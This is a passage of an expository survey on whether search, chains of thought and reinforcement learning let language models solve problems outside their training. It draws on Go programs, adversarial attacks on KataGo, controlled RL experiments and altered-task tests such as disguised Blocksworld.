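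Every search method does as well as blind guessing on average over such problems, and so does every person. Nobody could learn from experience in a world like that, but people plainly do, so the theorems can't be an argument against machines in particular. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure does not weight every environment equally, and could not, since there are infinitely many. They allow that some other theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but in 2007 they knew of none.

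The theorems do rule out a search method that beats blind guessing on every conceivable kind of problem. A method beats guessing only if the candidates it tries first tend to be right for the problems it meets. Universal search tries short programs first, whereas a language model tries whatever its training has made probable. A reasoning model's search therefore depends on its training even when the problem is new.

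### What a chain of thought lets a model compute

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token. This limits how much step-by-step work they can do before answering. For example, someone tracking the order of five cups through a thousand swaps, one at a time, needs a thousand steps, but a transformer that answers at once has only its layers, perhaps a hundred. Theorists strongly suspect, though they have not proved, that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of swaps of every length. With a chain of thought, the model can write down the new order of the cups after each swap and continue from there.

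William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general version of this in 2023. If the chain of thought can grow polynomially with the length of the question, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, given certain assumptions about the network's design and numerical precision.

The proof shows what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, but it does not show that training will find them. For example, a transformer with the right weights could work through every combination in the Game of 24, yet GPT-4's chains of thought nearly always failed at the game.

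### How likely the right proposal is

A practical search makes proposals and checks them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives the earlier formula, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1/1,000, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of success. With p = 1/1,000,000, they give 0.1%, and reaching 63% would take a million attempts. As a rule of thumb, a search needs about 1/p attempts. Search can make a rare success dependable, but it does nothing when p is zero, and a very small p may require more attempts than anyone can run.

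In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues point out that repeated sampling from a language model tends to produce near-duplicates instead of different ideas. The formula still holds, since separate samples on one problem are still independent. But the repetition helps explain why p can be so small, because the model keeps producing the same few approaches and none of them works.

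Researchers set aside a thousand mathematics problems on which a model with 32 billion parameters had failed 128 times out of 128. With another 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 19.0% of them, so a long run of failures is poor evidence that the chance of success is zero. If the chance of success on each attempt were 1 in 500, all 128 attempts would fail 77% of the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to write up to ten hints for each problem, rewarding it when a hint led the larger model to a correct answer. When the larger model spread 128 attempts per problem across the hints, it solved 39.2% of the problems, although its weights had not changed.

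The larger model could therefore carry out solutions that it seldom tried without hints. The hints also helped a 70-billion-parameter model from another family. Labiad and colleagues also looked for leaked answers, because a hint-writer might solve the problem and pass on the answer. These comparisons also depend on the sampling settings. When Labiad and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with hints, the advantage disappeared once the sampling without hints used settings that allowed more variety.

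Checking each step can shorten a search far more than better hints can. Suppose a solution has 12 steps and each step has 10 options, only one of them right, which gives 10^12 combinations. A search that can check only complete combinations may have to try them all, which would take over eleven days at a million checks per second. If it can check each step before taking the next, it needs at most 10 checks per step, or 120 in total.

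The check has to establish that a step leads towards a solution, which is much harder than establishing that the step is valid. The bad first step in the Game of 24, 4 + 9 = 13, was correct arithmetic. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that every line of an attempted proof follows from the ones before, but that doesn't show whether the attempt is getting closer to a complete proof.

Where such a check exists, search can find solutions far outside the training distribution, provided the individual steps are familiar. If each of the 12 steps is familiar, 120 checks will find the full sequence even if it has never appeared in any text. But if the model proposes one of the steps only once in a million attempts, that step alone takes about a million attempts. The objection that search "only recombines" is therefore serious for problems that need a step the model would almost never propose.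 For other problems, recombining familiar steps can still produce a great deal that is new, since nobody has tried most of the combinations.

### How often the verifier is wrong

The argument so far assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that 1 candidate in 10,000 is right, and that the verifier accepts every right candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts one right answer and about 100 wrong ones, so about 99% of the accepted answers are wrong. Generating more candidates doesn't change this proportion, since a million would yield 100 right answers and about 10,000 wrong ones.

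Suppose the same verifier is used on easier problems, where 1 candidate in 10 is right. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 100 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so 92% of the answers it accepts are correct. Someone who tested it only on familiar problems would conclude that it was reliable. On unfamiliar problems, p falls and most of the accepted answers are wrong, even if the verifier's error rate hasn't changed.

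That error rate may well rise too if the verifier is a trained model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) raises this concern about OpenAI's o3, which it speculates searches among chains of thought while another model judges them. Unlike a computer program, a chain of thought in ordinary language cannot be run on the worked examples, and the model that judges it may err on problems unlike those it was trained on.

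A second check would reduce the errors. If it also accepted 1% of wrong answers, independently of the first, about one wrong answer in 10,000 would pass both, and half of the accepted answers would be right. But two models with similar training probably make similar mistakes, so a second model may remove far fewer errors than this calculation suggests. An exact verifier avoids the problem, which is one reason search works so well in mathematics with a proof checker and in games with a fixed result.

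### Go with and without search

Go is the best-measured case of what search can add. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules determine the winner at the end, but in the middle of a game a program has far too many possible continuations to follow them all to the end, so it has to estimate who will win.

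Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which uses one neural network both to propose moves and to judge positions. Given a position, the network produces a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation moves down the tree by choosing the move with the highest value of

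Q + U, where U is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average estimate of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that estimate to update the averages along the path. At the end, the program favours the move it tried most often.

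In this formula, the network's proposals steer the search. Suppose two moves look equally good on average, but the network gave one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.001. The search will try the likelier move about 500 times before the unlikely move's bonus is as large. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, so it could try a good move with a very low probability rarely or not at all.

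The network learns from the search as well as guiding it. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the choices the search made, and its estimates of who will win come closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides the next search. Earlier versions first learned from thousands of games between people, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play (DeepMind, 2017). After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

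To measure what search contributed during play, Silver and colleagues also tested the neural network from a larger version of the program without search, having it play the move it rated most probable. The network alone scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With tree search and five seconds per move, the same program scored 5,185. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, though confirming this would take too many games to be practical.

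This is unusually clear evidence that search adds strength, because the network was the same in both cases. If anything, the comparison understates search's contribution, since the network learned its skill by training to match the results of searches. Even without search, its rating came close to the 3,144 points of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which did use search.

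AlphaGo Zero also discovered corner sequences that its developers had not given it. Some were standard among professionals, but it came to prefer variations that had been unknown. These new variations meet the developer-aware standard, because neither the program nor its developers had them at the start. But the developers knew the program would play Go and chose a network and training method to suit the game, so the task does not meet that standard.

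### Trading training for search

A program's builders can use computation for training or for search during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far one can replace the other. He used Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because changing the board's size makes the game easier or harder. He trained about 200 networks with the method used for AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training.

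On a 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. He thinks the two trade off so evenly because search has to find a good move only for the position on the board, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might come up. For any one network, the gains from more search also levelled off eventually.

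*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, so those gains are not peculiar to Hex. The trade-off between training and search is a reason for some caution about reasoning models. If more training could have produced the same improvement as search, then search may only have moved computation from training to use, without adding a new kind of ability.

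Jones's results and the AlphaGo Zero results both use Elo ratings, which are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. The strongest evidence about the limits of search in Go comes from players whose results violate this assumption.

### Positions that defeat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns through self-play and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent purely to beat it. The opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its moves. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

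The resulting player loses to human amateurs, but it lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

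The positions are out-of-distribution because games between two copies of a strong player seldom produce these rings, even though the board and rules are the same as in training. KataGo looks ahead before every move, but it still lost 72% of the games when Wang and colleagues increased this search to ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others. The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new program built around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's design. They trained new adversaries against each of the three defences.

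| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the adversary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
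| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

More search reduced the original adversary's win rate from 97% at 4,096 positions to 72% at ten million, about 2,400 times as much search. The two largest settings were tested in only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance. Rows for different programs also use different adversaries, some trained much more than others, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

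Search was more effective against some attacks. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. The experiments don't show why some versions of the trick still work against deep search and others fail.

A likely reason why search often fails here is that it relies on the network both to propose moves and to evaluate the position at the end of each line. If the network gives a low probability to the moves that would save the ring, and then rates the doomed ring as safe, thousands of simulations repeat the same mistake. Applying the rules would correct it, but only on lines that reach the capture. The program therefore has both the proposal limit and the verifier limit in these positions, although it had seemed to have neither.

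Training KataGo against these attacks taught it to handle the examples but not the general shape. After each round, it could beat the attacker it had just trained against more than 95% of the time, but it then lost to a new one, which usually used a different ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences are minor to a person, and an amateur who understands the danger can handle them all. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the type of network is not the cause, since the vision transformer had the same flaw. They suspect that self-play gives a program too little variety.

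These results don't show that KataGo often blunders against ordinary opponents. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years without finding the trick, and the adversaries used a great deal of computation to search for weaknesses. Nobody has tested a human champion in a comparable way. But the comparison with amateurs still counts against the program, because amateurs can see what is wrong with the ring.

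### What a closed game leaves out

Go gives search advantages that most tasks do not. A player never has more than 362 possible moves, counting a pass, so the best move is always among the options even if the network rates it low, whereas a research problem has no complete list of options. Finished Go games can also be scored automatically and exactly, and AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million practice games of the same task it would later face. Nobody can score 29 million business plans or essays in the same way. The large gain from search in Go is therefore weak evidence of how much search would help on tasks where the options are open-ended and the results are hard to judge.

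In 2024, ARC Prize contrasted o3 with AlphaZero, which can learn to generate and judge its own moves without outside help. ARC Prize said o3 depended on chains of thought that people had written and labelled. DeepSeek's R1-Zero soon weakened that contrast by learning to reason without worked examples, but it still needed questions with known answers.

It is also hard to tell what the failures in Go imply for other systems. Tseng and colleagues argue that if strongly superhuman programs cannot be made robust in Go, which has fixed rules and a clear goal, then robustness in open-ended settings will probably be harder still. That is plausible, but they also suspect that self-play is part of the problem, in which case language models might be less vulnerable. A program that has only played itself has seen a narrow range of play, whereas a language model learns from varied text by millions of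 people. Experiments on Go programs cannot show whether that variety removes blind spots like the ring or only makes them harder to find.

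## Training experiments with known data

Outsiders seldom know what data a language model was trained on, so researchers either take an openly published model and control only its latest round of training, or invent tasks and facts that no earlier text could have contained. Most of these experiments test what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

### What a base model can do with enough attempts

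Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model produced itself, so it may only make the model do more often what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after training. They reasoned that if the training adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model even when both have many attempts.

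Their most controlled experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an openly published model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and held back 821 others. They also tested it on MATH500, which they call out-of-domain because its problems come from a different collection, though they are still mathematics problems, and easier ones.

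| Training steps | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, training nearly tripled the success rate for a single attempt. But with 256 attempts per problem, the fully trained model solved about 43 fewer problems than the base model.

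A model can lose problems in this way because training concentrates it on whichever approaches earned the most reward. Suppose a rarer approach solves a problem in 1% of attempts. The model then has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but if training cuts the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 23%. Testing the model once per problem would not reveal this loss.

Yue and colleagues found similar results with other models and subjects. On Minerva, another set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base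 model had solved all but one of those.

Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind the rarest successes to check. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound chain for five of the base model's six problems. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole suite of tests by luck.

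They conclude that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can do. The evidence for this stronger claim is weaker. To show that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning, they measured the probability the base model gave to the trained model's answers, but for only two problems. Their own results also include exceptions to the claim that base models consistently come out ahead. Models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three of the six also did so on the held-back Omni-MATH problems. The margins are at most 1.2 points, which is too small to be good evidence of new abilities.

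A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, however, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. A network of this size can therefore learn to do more than its base version can, and the limit is probably what the model can find by itself during training.

### Starting from no successes at all

When a base model solves 96% of a test in 256 attempts, almost no problems remain on which a trained model could show a new ability. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that the negative results hold only for tasks like this, where the base model already does well. The obvious remedy is to test on problems the base model never solves.

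In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built DELTA, a set of programming problems, partly for experiments in which the training data is known. They credit an earlier project, ProRL, with extending a model's abilities on letter puzzles that its base model did badly on. However, they note that much of the evidence for such gains comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell what a model learned and how.

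Sun and colleagues based their main test on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. The factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape and route the robot according to that colour, or add a colour to the end. One family of puzzles asks for a factory that accepts only robots whose tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers wrote 742 such puzzles for training and 100 for testing, and invented a text notation for the solutions.

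Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for each test case that a factory handled correctly, but training stalled after about 100 steps, with hardly any complete solutions. They continued from that point, rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved the whole test set.

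This is a clear counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what it manages in 128 attempts, but it doesn't show that training created a solution from nothing. At the standard setting of 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts per puzzle, 450 steps add up to about 346,000 attempts. A success rate too low to show up in 128 attempts can still produce some successes in 346,000, especially after partial credit has moved the model closer to a solution.

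Yue and colleagues concede that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. Almost no solution has a probability of exactly zero under the base model, so "beyond the base model" means very little if taken literally. It is more useful to ask how small a probability training can build on, and Sun and colleagues answer that it can be much smaller than Yue and colleagues' tests could detect.

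The novelty of the puzzles is debatable. The notation was new, and solutions to the original game had survived only as pictures on old websites. Sun and colleagues also say that the two kinds of building block require strategies unlike those of ordinary programming. But they compare the game to building finite-state automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time, and building one that detects a pattern is a standard textbook exercise. The model may therefore have adapted a familiar idea to unfamiliar notation. The test puzzles also came from the same family as the training puzzles and differed only in their colour patterns.

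The method also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little but the model never produced a complete solution. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with easier puzzles. Practice on a different kind of pattern-matching led to near mastery of the main family, but practice on about equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers didn't. The model seems to have needed some intermediate success structurally related to the final task, and for a truly unfamiliar problem nobody may know what would provide it.

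### Reaching solutions without changing the model

Labiad and colleagues trained a small model to write hints, which helped a larger model with problems it had failed, without changing the larger model's weights. They trained the hint-writer on 10,776 problems, each of which the larger model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and tested it on a thousand others that the larger model had failed every time.

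Several comparisons show where the improvement came from:

| What the 32-billion-parameter model received | Problems solved in 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| No hints | 19.0% |
| General advice, such as to look for symmetry | 22.6% |
| The trained hint-writer's hints for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Hints from the small model before training | 28.9% |
| Hints from the small model after training | 39.2% |

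Most of the benefit depended on hints that suited the problem. There was a smaller benefit on 1,382 problems from a collection that the hint-writer had not trained on, where the larger model's score rose from 11.3% to 18.6%. These problems were out-of-distribution by source, but they were still competition mathematics.

The result supports part of what Yue and colleagues say, since the larger model needed no further training to solve these problems. But it counts against using a fixed number of attempts to measure the limit of a model's abilities, because the model solved twice as many problems in the same number of attempts when it had hints. Reinforcement learning had improved the search by changing a separate network.

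Labiad and colleagues also trained the small model to answer the problems itself. It then solved 16.3% of them in one attempt, compared with 0.23% for the larger model without hints. Allowing the small model 128 attempts raised its score only to 24.7%. This resembles the pattern that Yue and colleagues describe, in which training makes a model much more reliable on some problems without enabling it to solve many more. However, the comparison is between two different models, and the larger model had already failed these problems.

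### Combining familiar steps

Even the Manufactoria experiment doesn't fully control what the model had learned beforehand. Yuan and colleagues therefore made the individual skills artificial too. Each skill was predicting a function's output for a string of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats the last letter, then f turns "abc" into "cba", and g turns that into "cbaa". They first taught the model each function separately, by ordinary training on text, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function after another.

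The trained model could handle pairs of functions that it had not seen together. It also improved on chains of more than two functions, although the reinforcement learning had included none that long. These tests were out-of-distribution in their combinations and lengths, but the individual functions were all in the training data. Ordinary training on the same data, without reinforcement learning, produced neither result. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual functions.

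Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. It learned to combine functions when it practised on simple combinations. The model seems to have learned a general procedure for carrying the result of one step into the next. This can reasonably be called a new skill, even though every step was familiar.

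*Select and Improve* (2026) later reported a less favourable result. It used problems in modular arithmetic or similar finite number systems, where the answer to each part is used in the next. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts substantially improved a model that had first studied some worked two-part problems. Without those examples, the same training brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

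The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues' model could train on chains of two functions, whereas the model in *Select and Improve* had to start with at least three parts. A model that has never used the result of one step in the next may almost never get a long chain right, which would leave it with almost no reward to learn from. If so, reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills only when the first combinations are easy enough to get right by chance. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

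Experimenters also have to decide what counts as a new combination. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses 24 of the string functions, a test problem is out-of-distribution if its combination appears in neither stage of training. The paper argues that reinforcement learning's advantage over imitating worked examples lies in this kind of recombination. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a stricter rule for its chains of four or five functions. It puts all orderings of the same functions on the same side of the training-test split, so a test chain can't be a reordered training chain. But the initial training covers all 441 ordered pairs of its 21 functions, so every neighbouring pair in a test chain has appeared in training.

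Access to the result of each step may also help a system combine steps. A controlled experiment on ARC puzzles compared two ways of using extra computation at test time. In one, a neural network builds a program, using the unfinished program's output to choose each next operation. The other, *test-time fine-tuning*, adjusts the network's weights for the task at hand. The program-building method was better at composing new solutions. Fine-tuning seemed to work mainly by bringing out knowledge the model already had but was not using.

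### Harder, combined and different in kind

All these combinations use a strategy that the model has practised. *OMEGA* (2025) distinguishes such combinations from other kinds of novelty in mathematics, using three categories from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. An *exploratory* test requires the model to apply a known skill to a harder case, such as an octagon after training on hexagons. A *compositional* test requires it to combine two skills that it learned separately. A *transformative* test requires a different strategy from the one that worked in training.

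In *OMEGA*, reinforcement learning taught individual skills well, often to accuracy above 69%, even when the base model started with very low accuracy. But in almost every case, a model that had learned two skills failed on problems that needed both. In the transformative tests, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

DELTA applies the same three categories to programming. The model has to write a program that simulates objects bouncing inside a polygon and gives their exact positions at a certain time. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 basic problems, a thousand for each of six features, such as gravity or a rotating container. They then tested it on changes of each kind:

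| How the test differs from the training problems | Programs fully correct after training |
|---|---|
| New problems of the same basic difficulty | 70–85% |
| Easy tier, one step harder | 50–75% |
| Medium tier | 15–50% |
| Hard tier | Below 10% |
| Two features that were separate in training | 60–70% |
| Special motions, such as perfectly regular bouncing | Near zero |

The model had scored close to zero on the combined problems before training, so its improvement on them was large. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because joining two pieces of code often takes no new idea. In mathematics, a problem that needs two skills may also need an insight into how they fit together. If so, whether a model can generalise to new combinations depends partly on the subject.

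The failure on regular bouncing is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues say these cases require the model to discover new mathematical regularities. But a sufficiently accurate simulator should handle a ball that bounces straight up and down without treating it as a special case. Some of the failures could therefore come from programs that were only roughly right. *OMEGA*'s transformative tests are better evidence here because they are designed to require a new strategy.

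These failures are consistent with the success on Manufactoria, where the model also learned a strategy it had not been able to use, but over hundreds of training steps and with a reward each time it found a complete solution. In the transformative tests, it had to produce the new strategy without ever having been rewarded for it. The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can help a model acquire a new strategy through long practice, but that the resulting model is still poor at inventing one for a problem it has just met. The second finding matters most if general intelligence means being able to handle new kinds of problems on first meeting them.

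### Whether these models are too small

Experiments on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters may be a poor guide to the much larger systems that companies sell. A larger model starts with more techniques, so it may already use a strategy that a small model would have to develop. Sun and colleagues' results give some support to this. In 2025 they tested several models on medium-difficulty Manufactoria puzzles without training them for the task, and only OpenAI's GPT-5 had appreciable success.

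Making models larger doesn't seem to remove every limitation. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Labiad and colleagues' hints raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 26.2% to 34.3%, which suggests that larger models also miss some solutions. The gain was smaller, but they had chosen the problems because a different model failed them.

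The amount of training may matter as much as the size of the model. The bouncing-object experiment lasted 300 steps, and Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table above lasted 450. If Sun and colleagues had stopped their Manufactoria training at step 300, they would have reported that it failed. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would overtake the base model. The small-model experiments therefore show how training can succeed or fail, but they can't establish that a larger model trained for longer would fail on the same kind of task.

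### Facts that training implied but never stated

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) avoids the problem of size by using a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chaudhry and colleagues taught the model invented facts, then asked it about things that followed from them. For example, a model that learns from separate documents that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded must combine the two facts to answer that dogs are warm-blooded. The experiment replaced the real names with made-up ones, so the model could not have seen the facts before.

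The researchers taught the model two sets of facts, each from 7,140 documents. For the first set, they also trained it to think before answering, using a few demonstrations from another model and then reinforcement learning on 974 questions. They gave it no such practice on the second set, so questions about that set were out-of-distribution for the reasoning training, though not for the facts themselves. The second set had the same overall structure as the first, but five of its seven types of category had a different kind of property.

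Chaudhry and colleagues compared thinking with two other methods. In the first, they gave the model all the documents along with the question. In the second, they had a model write out what the documents implied and then trained on those extra statements. They also used reinforcement learning to train the models that answered without thinking, so that any advantage for thinking could not be due to reinforcement learning alone.

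On questions that required a chain of facts, thinking worked better than training on extra statements, and on some it worked about as well as having the documents in view. Thinking worked about equally well on the second set of facts, while the extra statements, which covered only the first set, gave no improvement there over ordinary training. The model had therefore learned a habit of recalling and combining facts that it could apply to new material. This is good evidence that reasoning can cause success on questions outside the reasoning training, because the comparison models had learned the same facts but answered without thinking.

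Thinking helped much less when the model had to reverse a single fact. In another test, the model learned descriptions of fictional celebrities, always with the name first, and then had to name the celebrity from a description. Without thinking, it failed even with 16 attempts. With thinking, it did better by going through the names it could remember. For instance, when asked about a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken, it recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer and many others, and rejected each because the description didn't match.

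The model searches for an answer and verifies it within a single chain of thought. It proposes a name, recalls the description in the order it learned, from name to description, and compares it with the question. It never learns to go directly from description to name. This works only if the right name comes up, so Chaudhry and colleagues had trained the model to produce random names from the list of 120. Even then, the model often checked candidates unreliably, and its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low. It did much better when the documents were in its context, which suggests that the main difficulty was recalling the facts from its weights rather than understanding what they implied.

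## Familiar tasks in altered form

Outsiders can't retrain most commercial models, but they can test them on altered versions of familiar tasks. An *alteration test* keeps the logic of a task and changes its wording, size or conventions. If the model's score falls, researchers usually infer that it had relied on seeing the task, or many like it, in training.

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still answers "Friday is the horse" has responded to the question's resemblance to the original riddle rather than to its content.

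A model that recalls many of its answers can lose only a few points when a familiar test is altered. Suppose it recalls the answers to a share r of the original questions and works out the rest with a success rate of s. Its score is r + (1 − r)s. If the alteration makes recall impossible but the questions no harder, the score falls by r(1 − s) to s. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.9, it drops only from 95% to 90%. The cowboy riddle is a harsher test because its alteration makes the remembered answer wrong. If the model still gives remembered answers to half the questions on a test of this kind, its score drops to (1 − r)s, or 45%.

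In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models and 100 people 30 pairs of riddles, each with an original and an altered version. The models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right, so the models' drop can't be explained by the altered riddles being harder for everyone. Some models could complete many of the original riddles almost word for word from the opening. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

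None of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about quick answers, but it doesn't show whether the models would catch the mistake with a long chain of thought. Even without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell much less than that of the other models.

### Block-stacking in disguise

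Planning has one of the longest records of alteration tests. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time and can move only a block with nothing on top of it. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 of these puzzles, each with three to five blocks. They then disguised the puzzles by changing the words, as Drew McDermott had done for a planning competition in 1998, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". In the word list in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a block on top of another "craves" it.

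The prompt still stated all the rules, so every plan for a plain puzzle had an exact counterpart in the disguised version. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that a conventional planning program solved all 600 disguised puzzles. GPT-4 solved 210 of the plain puzzles and one of the disguised ones. When random strings replaced the misleading words, it solved none. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, since changing names should not affect reasoning. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a similar failure in a model trained on planning tasks. The model solved no disguised puzzles and tended to write moves from ordinary Blocksworld, ignoring the new description.

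Valmeekam and colleagues also tested 50 people, but only on the plain version of the puzzle, and 39 found a valid plan. People would probably make more mistakes too if they had to "attack" objects that "crave" each other, so GPT-4's score may have fallen partly because the reworded puzzle is harder.

These results are now out of date. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and made a second version of every task with random strings for names. The models could not use outside tools, and a program checked every plan.

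| System | Plain tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when they were disguised, and some of that drop may be chance. Gemini 3 Pro did better on the disguised Blocksworld tasks, solving 39 of them and 35 of the 45 plain ones.

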